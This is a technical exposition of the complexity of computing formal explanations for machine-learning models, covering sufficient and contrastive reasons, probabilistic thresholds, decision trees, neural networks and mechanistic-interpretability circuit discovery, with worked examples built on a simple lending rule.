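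The filter makes explanations harder to check. For an arbitrary known classifier, checking sufficiency is coNP-complete, but checking that a sufficient reason also passes the coverage test is Π₂ᵖ-complete. A reason fails the test if there is a rival that is sufficient, covers every realistic input the original covers, and covers at least one more. The first two conditions are claims about all realistic inputs, so failure has the form "there is ... for all ...", which puts passing the test in Π₂ᵖ.

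Without constraints, the filter has no effect on subset-minimal reasons, because none of them covers every input that another covers. The additional difficulty therefore comes entirely from the constraints. Each explanation still concerns one input, but comparing its coverage with that of other explanations requires information about all realistic inputs.

### Explanation sizes on real data

Yu and colleagues measured how much restricted explanations differ from unrestricted ones in practice. They extracted if-then rules from each dataset, such as "if the relationship is husband, then the marital status is married", instead of training a detector. Every rule holds for all the training data, and an input counts as realistic if it obeys all the rules. They used 24 public datasets and divided numerical features into four, five or six intervals, which gave 62 versions of the datasets.

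The table shows the average size of the smallest explanations for the binarized neural network, one of the three kinds of model they explained, on four datasets. "Adult" contains census data for predicting income, "compas" and "recidivism" are about reoffending, and "lending" is about loans.

| Dataset | Features | Sufficient, no rules | Sufficient, with rules | Contrastive, no rules | Contrastive, with rules |
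|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 65 | 7.51 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 2.15 |
| compas | 16 | 4.40 | 2.79 | 1.19 | 1.30 |
| lending | 35 | 4.36 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
| recidivism | 29 | 7.01 | 4.01 | 1.42 | 1.82 |

Sufficient reasons shrank by 37–60%, while contrastive reasons grew by 9–54%. The sizes changed far more for some individual inputs. Across all the datasets, the smallest sufficient reason fell from 17 features to 2 in some cases, and the smallest contrastive reason rose from 2 features to 13 in others.

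The rules did not make the computation much slower. For the networks, the average time per sufficient reason fell from 196 to 152 milliseconds, and the time per contrastive reason rose from 179 to 199. A larger slowdown was possible, because a set of rules can encode any 3SAT formula and so can be a very hard detector. But the networks were small, with at most 64 units in a hidden layer, so the experiment does not show how the method would perform on larger ones.

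Applying the rules also improved the results of popular methods that offer no guarantee. Without rules, only 7% of the explanations that Anchors produced for the networks were sufficient, compared with 70% when only inputs that obey the rules counted. For SHAP, with the features that contribute positively taken as the explanation, the share rose from 59% to 95%. Many of the counterexamples to these explanations were therefore combinations of values that the rules exclude.

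The value of these improvements depends on whether the rules hold for new inputs. The rules averaged more than 99% accuracy on held-out data, but each dataset produced almost 2,000 of them on average. If 2,000 rules each fail for 1% of new inputs, the average new input breaks 20 of them. An explanation that relies on a broken rule may not be sufficient for real inputs. Yu and colleagues therefore provide an algorithm that identifies a minimal set of rules behind each sufficient reason, so users can check whether those rules are plausible.

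## Explanations that hold on average over data

Rare exceptions can make a strict explanation long. For example, suppose a model with eleven binary features returns x1, but reverses the answer when exactly one of the other ten features is 0. At the input where every feature is 1, changing any single feature changes the output, so the only sufficient reason contains all eleven features. Yet if we fix only x1, the output stays the same in 1,014 of the 1,024 settings of the other ten features, or about 99%.

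Detectors shorten explanations by ruling out unrealistic completions. Another way to shorten them is to keep all the completions but allow a small share of exceptions. This changes how local and global explanations compare. For a decision tree with independent features, finding a subset-minimal explanation becomes hard for a single input but stays easy for the average over all inputs. For neural networks, the published comparison depends on a difference in how local and global explanations are defined.

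### A threshold instead of certainty

Bassan and colleagues, in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, use a threshold δ between 0 and 1 and a distribution D over inputs. A set S is a local δ-sufficient reason at x if

P(z ~ D)[ f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S ] ≥ δ.

It is a global δ-sufficient reason if the average of this probability over inputs x drawn from D is at least δ:

E(x ~ D) [ P(z ~ D)[ f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S ] ] ≥ δ.

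The left sides are the local and global values of S. If all inputs are equally likely, these values equal the shares of preserved completions from the counting question. For the lending rule, (x1 OR x2) AND x3, the global value is then 104/128 = 0.8125 for {3} and 56/64 = 0.875 for {1,3}.

The global definition requires only the average over inputs to meet the threshold δ, so a global reason can fall below δ on some inputs. At δ = 0.85, for example, {1,3} is a global reason, but it preserves the verdict in only half of the completions for applicants with a clean record and no salary, who make up a quarter of all applicants.

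### Why the average never falls

The table gives the values of every set for the lending rule with uniform inputs, leaving out the irrelevant envelope. The local column is for the applicant (0,1,1), who has no salary but has a guarantor and a clean record, and gets the loan.

| Fixed features | Local value at (0,1,1) | Global value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.375 | 0.531 |
| {1} | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| {2} | 0.5 | 0.5625 |
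| {3} | 0.75 | 0.8125 |
| {1,2} | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| {1,3} | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| {2,3} | 1 | 0.875 |
| {1,2,3} | 1 | 1 |

Fixing feature 1 lowers the local value from 3/8 to 1/4, because approval is less common among applicants without a salary. Fixing feature 2 as well raises it to 1/2. The global value rises at both steps.

Knowing that an applicant has no salary makes an approval harder to predict and a refusal easier, because only one of the four applicants without a salary gets the loan. Fixing feature 1 lowers the local value by 1/8 for that applicant and raises it by 1/8 for the other three. Of the four applicants with a salary, two are approved and two are refused, so the changes cancel. The average over all eight applicants rises by 1/32, from 0.531 to 0.5625.

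The same reasoning applies to every model. Fixing the features in S divides the inputs into groups with the same values on S. If a share p of a group has output 1, those inputs have local value p and the others have local value 1 − p. The group's average local value is p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p). The term 2p(1 − p) is the group's Gini impurity, the probability that two random members have different outputs. The global value is therefore one minus the expected impurity.

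Fixing another feature t splits each group in two. If a share q of the group has t = 1, and the shares of output 1 in the two parts are p₁ and p₀, the group's average value rises by

2q(1 − q)(p₁ − p₀)².

This is never negative, so the global value is monotone, which means it never falls when we fix more features. Bassan and colleagues prove this for any distribution, including ones with dependent features, and for models with more than two classes or continuous inputs.

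Monotonicity depends on taking the average, and can fail if a global reason must instead reach the threshold at every input. In a majority vote of three features, every input has a local value of 1/2 when no feature is fixed. Fixing feature 1 lowers the value of (1,0,0) to 1/4, so the lowest value over all inputs also falls.

For thresholds below 1, a function can have more than one subset-minimal global reason. At δ = 0.85, the lending rule has two, {1,3} and {2,3}. At δ = 0.6, its minimal reasons are {3} and {1,2}, which differ in size. Bassan and colleagues use a majority vote over an odd number of features to show that the number of minimal reasons can be exponential. In this vote, all sets of the same size have the same global value, and larger sets have higher values. With 21 features and a threshold between the values for 10 and 11 features, every set of 11 is minimal, so there are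 352,716 minimal reasons.

### Greedy deletion with a threshold

Greedy deletion still finds a subset-minimal global reason. It stops when removing any single feature would bring the value below δ. By monotonicity, removing more features can't raise the value, so no proper subset of the result reaches δ.

One pass through the features is enough, because a feature that the procedure can't drop now can't be dropped later either. The order matters again, though. At δ = 0.6, the procedure ends with {1,2} if it drops feature 3 first, and with {3} if it drops feature 1 first. (The loop that Bassan and colleagues print stops as soon as one removal would fail. Their proof describes the correct rule, which is to stop when every removal would fail.)

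For a single input, greedy deletion can stop too early. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that amounts to a model with three features that returns 0 only when exactly two of them are 1. At the input (1,1,1), the output is 1. Fixing any one or two features gives a local value of 1/2, but fixing none gives 5/8. At δ = 5/8, no single feature can be dropped from the full set, even though the empty set is a valid reason.

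### Decision trees

For a decision tree with independent features, each global value takes polynomial time to compute. The algorithm sums over the same pairs of leaves as the global count, but weights each pair by its probability. That probability is the product of three others: that the fixed features satisfy both paths, that the starting input's free features satisfy the first path, and that the completion's free features satisfy the second. With n features and m leaves, greedy deletion needs n such sums of at most m² terms.

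Computing the local value of a given set is also easy for a tree, but Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a subset-minimal local reason for every tree and threshold, even with uniform inputs. At δ = 1 the problem is easy, as described earlier.

The proof starts from the problem of finding a clique, a set of points in a graph that are all linked to each other. It translates this into a problem about a formula whose clauses contain at most two variables each. Some of the variables have fixed true/false values, and the problem is to decide whether we can free one or more of them without lowering the expected number of true clauses when every free variable takes a random value. A tree can represent this problem. For example, if the number of clauses is a power of two, the tree's first tests can use extra coin-flip features to choose a clause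 at random, and later tests can evaluate that clause. The probability that the tree outputs 1 is then the expected share of true clauses.

The effect of freeing one variable depends on which others are free, so an algorithm can't evaluate the variables one at a time. In the clause "a OR NOT b", with both variables true, freeing a lowers the probability that the clause is true from 1 to 1/2. Freeing b afterwards raises it to 3/4.

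Arenas and colleagues prove that finding a minimum-size local reason is hard for every fixed δ in (0, 1]. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) shows that even approximating the smallest size is hard, because it is NP-hard to distinguish trees that have a very small and very reliable reason from trees in which even moderately reliable reasons need almost all the features. Global reasons with δ below 1 lack the uniqueness that made the smallest one easy to find. Bassan and colleagues leave open whether their results can be improved for decision trees.

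Some trees are easier to explain at a single input. For each node in a tree, Arenas and colleagues count the features that appear both below that node and elsewhere in the tree. They call the largest count the tree's split number. If the split number is bounded by a constant, an algorithm that works up from the leaves can find even a minimum-size local reason in polynomial time.

Subset-minimal reasons are also easy to find for monotone models whose completions are easy to count. A model is monotone if switching a feature from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. The lending rule is monotone, although its local values can fall, as the table shows. For an approved applicant, freeing a feature with value 0 can only raise the local value, and freeing a feature with value 1 can only lower it. If the current set contains a smaller reason, then either we can drop a feature with value 0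 without lowering the local value, or all the surplus features have value 1 and we can drop them one by one. Greedy deletion therefore works if it retries features that it couldn't drop before. At δ = 3/8, we can't drop feature 2 from {1,2} at (0,1,1), because {1} has a value of only 1/4. After we drop feature 1, we can drop feature 2 as well, because the empty set has a value of 3/8.

Practical methods can often handle the remaining cases. Arenas and colleagues encode the minimum-size question for a SAT solver. Each leaf contributes a power of two to the number of preserved completions, and the formula adds these numbers in binary. They report solving practical instances, including trees trained on handwritten digits. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022), the explanations computed for most tested inputs of large decision trees averaged about seven features, noticeably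 fewer than the tests on the path to the leaf.

### Networks on a listed dataset

Computing the global value exactly for a neural network with uniform inputs is #P-hard, and greedy deletion would have to do this n times. Sampling can estimate each value, but Bassan and colleagues leave open how to guarantee minimality when the values contain errors. Their positive result for networks uses an empirical distribution instead of a uniform one.

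With a listed dataset, the global value is easy to compute. For each row, an algorithm finds all rows that match it on S and calculates the share with the same output. The global value is the average of these shares. The network runs only once per row, and each later check compares pairs of rows. Greedy deletion therefore finds a subset-minimal global reason in polynomial time for any model that is fast to run.

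This method is fast because it uses only the network's outputs on the listed rows. Any two networks that give the same outputs on those rows get the same explanations. If each row has a different application number, fixing that number alone gives a global value of 1, even if the network does not use it. A continuous feature whose value never repeats has the same effect.

Bassan and colleagues contrast this with a proof that finding a subset-minimal local reason is NP-hard for networks on an empirical distribution. The proof uses a dataset with one row, in which every feature is 0, and explains an input in which every feature is 1. It takes a logical formula ψ and asks whether any assignment makes it true. If ψ is true when all its variables are true, the answer is already yes. Otherwise, the proof builds a network that computes

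ψ OR (x1 AND x2 AND ... AND xn).

The features in S keep the value 1, and the others take the value 0 from the listed row. On this input, the network returns 1 if S contains every feature or if ψ is true when the variables in S are true and the rest are false. A subset-minimal sufficient reason at δ = 1 is therefore the full set exactly when ψ is never true.

This argument doesn't fit the stated definition, which uses only rows that agree with x on S. The all-zero row differs from the all-one input on every feature, so no row matches any non-empty S, and the conditional probability is undefined. The proof requires running the network on mixtures of two inputs, as in the baseline variant of SHAP, but the global algorithm uses only complete rows.

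The proven gap at δ = 1 (certainty) disappears when both questions use the same definition. The table shows how hard it is to find a subset-minimal reason for a listed input and for the whole dataset. Bassan and colleagues prove the polynomial-time entry for global reasons on listed rows and the hardness entry for local reasons with mixtures. The other two entries follow from the definitions and a small extension of their hardness proof.

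| What the network runs on | Local, δ = 1 | Global, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed rows only | P | P |
| Mixtures of two rows | NP-hard | NP-hard |

When the average is taken only over listed rows, a local reason at δ = 1 must separate x from every row with a different output. Adding features can't undo a separation, so greedy deletion finds a subset-minimal reason. For δ below 1, adding features can lower the local value, and the published hardness proof doesn't establish whether a subset-minimal reason is hard to find.

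With mixtures, two rows are enough to make the global question hard. Let the dataset contain the all-one row and the all-zero row, add a feature y, and let the network compute (ψ AND y) OR (all features are 1). The network outputs 1 on the all-one row and 0 on the all-zero row. For a set S that leaves out some feature to be a global reason, the network must output 1 on the mixture with 1s exactly in S, which requires S to contain y and to make ψ true. It must also output 0 on the opposite mixture, which it then does because y is 0 there. So a global reason smaller than the full set exists exactly when some assignment makes ψ true.

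### What "no bounded approximation" means

Bassan and colleagues also state that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the smallest local reason within any bounded factor, even when the dataset has only one row. A single row can be mixed with the explained input in 2ⁿ ways, one for each set S.

For contrastive reasons, the claim holds because a valid explanation may not exist. If a network computes ψ, with the same all-one input and all-zero row, a contrastive reason is a set of features that makes ψ true when changed to 0. An approximation algorithm must return some valid set, however large, whenever one exists, so it would decide whether ψ can be true.

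Sufficient reasons need a different argument because the full set of features is always sufficient. An algorithm can check whether the empty set is sufficient and, if it is not, return all n features, which is at most n times the minimum number. The published proof does not account for this and treats deciding whether a sufficient reason exists as the hard problem.

A slightly weaker result holds if we extend the network's final AND with many features that ψ does not use. The reason then needs only a small set of ψ's variables if ψ is satisfiable, but must contain every feature, including the added ones, if it is not. With enough added features, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve an approximation factor of n^(1−ε) for any ε > 0, unless P = NP. This also rules out any constant factor, although a factor of n is achievable.

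### Certainty on listed rows is set cover

If the network runs only on listed rows and δ is 1, finding a smallest reason becomes a set cover problem, both locally and globally. The goal in set cover is to choose as few sets as possible from a collection so that together they contain every item on a list. Here each feature acts as a set. In the local case, the items are the rows whose output differs from that of x, and a feature covers the ones that differ from x on that feature. In the global case, the items are pairs of rows with different outputs, and a feature covers the pairs whose two rows differ on it.

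Suppose the lending data contain two approvals, A = (1,1,1,1) and B = (0,1,1,0), and three refusals, (0,0,1,1), (1,1,0,1) and (0,1,0,0). The refusals differ from A on the features {1,2}, {3} and {1,3,4}. A local reason for A must include at least one feature from each of these sets, so the smallest are {1,3} and {2,3}. The refusals differ from B on {2,4}, {1,3,4} and {3}. A global reason must include at least one feature from every set for both A and B, and the smallest is {2,3}.

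Both problems are NP-hard, because we can encode any set cover problem as a dataset with one feature for each set. One row is all zeros and has output 1. Each item has a row with output 0, which has a 1 in the features whose sets contain that item and 0 elsewhere. The smallest local reason for the all-zero row is then a smallest cover. It is also the smallest global reason, because every pair of rows with different outputs includes the all-zero row. The global problem is a form of feature selection, which means choosing which columns of a dataset to keep. Chen, Hong and Wang (1997) showed in *The Minimum Feature Subset Selection Problem* that selecting the smallest set of features is NP-hard.

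A well-known approximation method for set cover repeatedly chooses the feature that covers the most uncovered items. The resulting cover is at most 1 + ln(m) times as large as the smallest one, where m is the number of items. For 10,000 rows, this factor is at most about 10 for a local reason and 18 for a global one, where the items are pairs of rows with different outputs and there can be 25 million of them. A local reason on listed rows therefore has a useful approximation, unlike in the result for mixtures.

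### Diminishing and increasing returns

For thresholds below 1, Bassan and colleagues look for approximations by examining the gain from each added feature. A function of sets is submodular if the gain from adding a feature never grows as the set gets larger, and supermodular if the gain never shrinks.

The global sufficient value is supermodular if the features are independent. In the lending rule, fixing feature 1 raises the global value by 0.031 when nothing else is fixed, by 0.0625 when either feature 2 or feature 3 is fixed, and by 0.125 when both are. The gain cannot shrink as more features are fixed, because it is an average of squared effects. Fixing another feature splits each effect into several that average to the original, and the average of their squares is at least the square of their average.

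The local value has neither property. At (1,1,1), fixing feature 1 adds 1/8 when nothing else is fixed, 0 when feature 2 is fixed, and 1/4 when feature 3 is fixed.

A set S of features is a δ-contrastive reason if varying them while the rest stay fixed changes the output with probability at least δ. The global version again averages this probability over inputs. The average equals one minus the global sufficient value of the features outside S, so it is also monotone, and it is submodular if the features are independent. In the lending rule, letting feature 1 vary adds 0.125 to the average when all other features are fixed, but only 0.031 when features 2 and 3 already vary.

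A strict contrastive reason needs only one completion that changes the output, so the probability of a change has to be above zero. Setting δ to 1 requires that probability to equal one, so it doesn't recover the strict definition, although Bassan and colleagues say that it does. In the lending rule, even freeing every feature changes the output with an average probability of only 0.469.

Their numerical examples of local contrastive values also contain an error, because they list the probability that the output does not change. The table gives the corrected values for the lending rule at (1,1,1).

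| Features that vary | Printed value | Probability of a change |
|---|---|---|
| none, {1} or {2} | 1 | 0 |
| {3}, {1,3} or {2,3} | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {1,2} | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| {1,2,3} | 3/8 | 5/8 |

The conclusion that the local value is neither submodular nor supermodular still holds, because freeing feature 1 adds 0 when no other feature is free, 1/4 when feature 2 is free, and 1/8 when both 2 and 3 are. In the other example, x1 OR x2 at the input (0,1), the probability of a change is 1/2 when only feature 2 is free and 1/4 when both features are, so the local contrastive value isn't monotone either.

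### What the approximation bounds require

Submodularity gives a guarantee for a greedy method that starts with no features and keeps adding the one with the largest gain until the value reaches δ. For global contrastive reasons on a dataset with |D| rows and independent features, Bassan and colleagues use a 1982 theorem by Wolsey to show that the method finds a reason whose size is within a factor of O(ln |D|) of the smallest. For sufficient reasons, their bound has an extra term that depends on how much the gains vary.

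Independence between features matters for these bounds. Let f = x1, and let the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 have probabilities 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3. With nothing fixed, the global sufficient value is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Fixing x2 raises it to 0.60, because x2 carries information about x1. Once x1 is fixed, the value is already 1, so the gain from fixing x2 falls from 0.08 to 0, which violates supermodularity. Monotonicity still holds, so greedy deletion remains correct.

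Real datasets almost never have independent features. Exact independence in a finite dataset requires every combination of the values its features take to appear as a row. If k features vary, the dataset needs at least 2ᵏ rows, so a million rows allow at most 19 varying features. An algorithm can then try every set of varying features in polynomial time and find the smallest reason exactly. The O(ln |D|) bound adds little here, because even the set of all varying features satisfies it.

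The submodular bound can be more useful when the data distribution is not given as a list of rows. For a decision tree of depth d whose features are independent fair coin flips, every global contrastive value is a multiple of 4⁻ᵈ. Wolsey's theorem then gives an approximation factor of at most about 1 + 1.4d, however many features the tree uses.

The bound for sufficient reasons has a further problem, because its proof first removes as redundant any feature whose gain is zero when nothing else is fixed. In the parity of two fair coin flips, neither feature has any gain by itself, so the proof would remove both, even though together they determine the output. With supermodular values, features may be useful only in combination, and a method that adds one feature at a time can miss them.

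Bassan and colleagues also claim a lower bound that matches the contrastive result for datasets without independence. Their proof uses only listed rows, but it encodes set cover incorrectly. It turns each set into a pair of rows that differ on that set, and the pair counts only if all of the set's members are free to vary. The task is then to choose the fewest members that include all the members of enough sets, rather than to choose the fewest sets.

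### Short reasons for most single inputs

Local methods for networks often guarantee only the weaker property that no single feature can be dropped. *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) tests this on binarized networks that distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. Allowing exceptions in 1% of completions shortened the average explanation for 0 versus 8 from 28.8 features to 10.1. Across six pairs of digits, the shorter explanations had 35–65% as many features as the strict ones but took about 60 to 680 times as long to compute. For 0 versus 8, 11 runs reached the time limit.

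Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) prove in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* that a fast algorithm can find short local reasons for most inputs of any model. The user chooses an error ε (the share of completions that may change the output) and a failure rate η (the share of inputs for which the algorithm may fail). With uniform inputs, the size of the reason is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/η and the model's average certificate complexity, which is the average size of the smallest strict sufficient reason over all inputs. For the lending rule, this average is 1.5. The running time is also polynomial in the number of features.

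The algorithm relies on a decision tree that approximates the model, but it computes only the path that the explained input follows. A tree of depth 30 can have over a billion leaves, while one path has at most 30 tests. At each step, the algorithm adds the feature that most increases the output's stability under random changes to the other features, then follows the branch for that feature's value in the input. The features on the path form the explanation.

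A path usually gives a good explanation if the tree differs from the model on at most a fraction εη/2 of all inputs, which is 0.5% when ε and η are both 0.1. The tree gives the same answer to every input that reaches the same leaf. Leaves where the model disagrees with the tree on more than a fraction ε of the leaf's inputs can together contain at most a fraction η/2 of all inputs, because otherwise the total disagreement would exceed εη/2. Finally, the algorithm samples completions to check the explanation and returns nothing if the error is too high.

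Blanc and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the hardness results, because the algorithm may fail on some inputs. Its guarantee also limits the size of a reason relative to an average over the model, not to the smallest reason for that particular input, so the algorithm may miss an unusually short reason. If the average is large, the guarantee doesn't ensure a short explanation for any input. This is the case for a parity function, where every strict reason contains all the features.

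All the reasons also come from the same approximate tree, so this local method depends on a global description of the model. Blanc and colleagues point out that one could compute the tree's first few layers to learn about the model's overall behaviour, or compare two inputs by how far down the tree they follow the same path.

The guarantee is for inputs drawn uniformly at random, which limits its practical value. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images with 784 pixels, and nearly all of them look like static. Recognizable digits are so rare among them that the algorithm could fail on every digit and still stay within the guaranteed failure rate.

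## Circuits inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, looks for circuits rather than sets of input features. A circuit consists of some of the network's units and the connections between them, which together are supposed to produce a behaviour by themselves. A smallest circuit is harder to find for all inputs than for one input, the reverse of the earlier result for smallest sufficient reasons in neural networks.

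### What makes a circuit sufficient

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, call a circuit C of a network M sufficient if it reproduces the network's output in isolation. The definition has three versions:

- C is sufficient for one input x if C(x) = M(x).
- C is sufficient for a dataset if C(x) = M(x) for every x in the dataset.
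- C is globally sufficient if C(x) = M(x) for every possible x.

They use "local" for any finite set of known inputs, so the dataset version counts as local. The input and output units always stay in the circuit, and only hidden units can be removed.

Running a circuit in isolation requires choosing values for the removed units, because the remaining units still take input from them. Zero-ablation sets each removed unit to 0. Mean-ablation uses the unit's average value over some data. Activation patching uses the unit's value when the network runs on another input.

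The network for the lending rule, (x1 OR x2) AND x3, shows how much this choice matters. Its two hidden units are r = x3 and h = max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), and the network approves the loan if r − h is at least 1. The table shows the outputs of the circuit that keeps only r.

| Value used for h | (1,1,1,1), approved by the network | (0,0,1,1), refused by the network | Correct verdicts, all 16 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
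| 0 | Approved | Approved | 14 |
| Mean over all inputs, 1/4 | Refused | Refused | 10 |
| Value at (0,0,1,1), which is 1 | Refused | Refused | 10 |

With zero-ablation, the circuit is right for the first applicant and wrong for the second. Mean-ablation reverses these results. With zero-ablation, the circuit is sufficient for any dataset that has no applicants with a clean record but neither a salary nor a guarantor. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that zero is an arbitrary value and may misrepresent what a unit does in the full network. They study patching separately.

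A sufficient circuit for one input can also be uninformative. If we remove both hidden units by setting them to 0, the network refuses everyone. The circuit with no hidden units is therefore sufficient for each of the ten refused inputs, but it doesn't explain why the network refuses them.

### One run or a search

Checking a circuit on one input takes one run of the circuit and one of the network, and checking it on a dataset takes one such pair of runs per example. Unlike checking a sufficient reason, this requires no search through completions, because the removed units have fixed values.

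A circuit is globally sufficient if it agrees with the network on every input. Checking this is coNP-complete. It is in coNP because a single input on which the two disagree refutes the claim. The proof of hardness uses a network in which a hidden unit g computes a logical formula ψ and the output copies g. Removing g sets it to 0, so the output is always 0. The circuit without g is therefore globally sufficient exactly when ψ is never true, and deciding whether a formula is never true is coNP-hard.

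The minimum-size question is whether some circuit with at most k units passes these checks. For one input or a dataset, a given circuit can be checked quickly, so the question is in NP. For all inputs, the question has the form "there is a circuit such that for all inputs ...", which puts it in Σ₂ᵖ. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the local version is NP-complete and the global version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The table compares these results with those for input features in multilayer networks.

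| Question | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is this circuit sufficient? | P | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most k units? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For input features, the global minimum-size question is only coNP-complete because there is just one minimal global reason. Minimal circuits need not be unique, because duplicate units can replace each other. Suppose we add a second copy of h to the lending network, so that it approves the loan if r − h₁ − h₂ is at least 1. Either copy is enough for the network to refuse an applicant with neither a salary nor a guarantor. The circuits {r, h₁} and {r, h₂} are therefore both globally sufficient, and no smaller circuit is. Finding a smallest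 circuit then involves choosing between units.

### Why smallest circuits are hard to find

The hardness proof for one input starts from the problem of finding a clique of k points in a graph, meaning k points that are all linked to each other. The network has a single input, set to 1, and two hidden layers. The first hidden layer has one unit per point, which copies the input. The second has one unit per link, which is on only if the units for both its endpoints are on. The output is 1 if at least k(k − 1)/2 link units are on, which is the number of links in such a clique.

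The full network outputs 1 if the graph has enough links. If a circuit can have only k + k(k − 1)/2 hidden units, then to output 1 it must keep k(k − 1)/2 link units and the point units at their ends. That leaves room for only k points, and k points have that many links between them only if they form a clique. For k = 3, a sufficient circuit with six hidden units exists exactly when the graph contains a triangle.

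The problem remains hard even when the network is shallow and the target circuit is small. The network in the proof always has two hidden layers, and the size of the circuit depends only on k. The number of runs needed to try every circuit of a given size grows roughly as the number of units raised to that size. Under the usual assumptions of parameterized complexity, every algorithm for the problem has an exponent that grows with the size of the circuit.

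Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of approximation, including polynomial-time methods that can get arbitrarily close to the smallest circuit size. Their results do not rule out a polynomial-time method that always finds a circuit within some fixed factor of the smallest, such as twice its size.

The proof for all inputs starts from a list of conditions, each requiring three features to have particular values. Every input satisfies at least one condition. Deciding whether some k of the conditions still cover every input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The network has a pair of hidden units for each condition and outputs 1 if any condition holds, so its output is always 1. An additional unit forces every globally sufficient circuit to keep all the units that read the features. A circuit can therefore be made smaller only by dropping conditions, and a small enough circuit exists exactly when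 k conditions cover every input.

For a single input, one satisfied condition would be enough, and we could find it by going through the list. Over all inputs, we have to choose the conditions together, and even checking whether a choice covers every input is a coNP problem.

If the points in the clique construction are the network's input features, the construction also shows that finding a smallest sufficient reason for one input is NP-hard, even with a single hidden layer.

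### Which other questions differ

Adolfi and colleagues study several other questions about the units of a network:

- **Necessary circuit:** Are there at most k units that include at least one member of every sufficient circuit? Only hidden units should count, because the output unit belongs to every circuit and would be a trivial answer.
- **Ablation:** Can removing at most k units change the output? The global version requires the output to change on every input.
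- **Patching:** Can copying the values of at most k units from a run on a reference input give other inputs the reference input's output? In the lending network, copying h from (0,0,1,1) makes the network refuse everyone.
- **Robustness:** Does the output stay the same whenever at most k units are removed from a given set H?

The table gives the entries that they report. "In Σ₂ᵖ, NP-hard" means that the exact difficulty is unknown but lies between these two bounds.

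| Question | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit with at most k units | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Necessary circuit | In Σ₂ᵖ, NP-hard | In Σ₂ᵖ, NP-hard |
| Ablation | NP-complete | In Σ₂ᵖ, NP-hard |
| Patching | NP-complete | In Σ₂ᵖ, NP-hard |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | In Π₂ᵖ, coNP-hard |

Only the first row shows a proven difference in hardness between the local and global questions. For ablation and patching, the global question is at least NP-hard, but it may be no harder than the local one. Adolfi and colleagues conjecture that this difference extends to their other questions.

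For robustness, however, the local and global versions are equally hard. The global claim is that removing any small subset of H preserves the output on every input. One subset and one input are enough to refute it, so the question is in coNP. The paper also proves that the question is coNP-hard, so global robustness is coNP-complete, like local robustness.

The two cases do differ when H is small. For one input, we can try every subset of H, which takes at most 1,024 runs for ten units. For all inputs, the question is already coNP-complete when H contains one unit, as the network that copies ψ from the unit g shows. The paper's text extends the fast method for small H to all inputs, but its table of results correctly requires the number of input units to be small too.

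The upper bound for global necessary circuits depends on which circuits the chosen units must intersect. If they must intersect every circuit sufficient for at least one input, the question is in Σ₂ᵖ. The paper's main definition instead considers only circuits sufficient for all inputs. Recognizing those circuits is a coNP problem, which adds a quantifier to the question, so the stated bound doesn't follow.

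### Weaker kinds of minimality

Since smallest circuits are hard to find, Adolfi and colleagues propose a weaker goal, the quasi-minimal circuit. This is a sufficient circuit with at least one known breaking point, a unit whose removal makes the circuit insufficient. The other units may all be superfluous.

Binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit quickly. We list the hidden units in some order and consider the circuits that result from removing the first unit, the first two, and so on. The full network gives the right output, so if the circuit with no hidden units gives the wrong one, the output must change from right to wrong at some step. Testing the circuit halfway along the list shows which half contains such a step, and repeating this narrows the search to a single unit. A network with a million hidden units takes about 20 tests.

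The method works for one input or a dataset, because each test is quick. It does not work for refusals in the lending network, where the circuit with no hidden units is already right. For all inputs, each test is a coNP problem, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open the complexity of finding a quasi-minimal circuit. The guarantee would be the same, that the circuit matches the network on every input and that removing one known unit causes an error on at least one. Quasi-minimal patching is also in P for known inputs, and its complexity for all inputs is also open.

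This guarantee says very little about size. The whole lending network is quasi-minimal for all inputs, since removing h gives a wrong verdict for (0,0,1,1). Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish three stronger notions, using an example with six units:

v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2, v6 = 0.

The output is the XOR of all six units, so it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The duplicates cancel, which leaves x2. The table shows circuits that compute x2 for every input.

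| Kind of minimality | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some known unit breaks the circuit | All six units |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single unit breaks it | {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5} |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is sufficient | {v2, v4} |
| Minimum-size | No sufficient circuit has fewer units | {v1} |

For strict sufficient reasons, the second and third notions are the same, because adding features to a sufficient reason never makes it insufficient. But adding units to a circuit can make it insufficient. For example, the circuit {v1} computes x2, but {v1, v2} computes x1 XOR x2.

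Greedy deletion can therefore end with a circuit much larger than the smallest one. In this example, it can remove v6 but none of the other units, because removing v1 makes the output 0 and removing any of the others leaves its duplicate uncancelled. It ends with five units, whatever order it tries them in, although one is enough.

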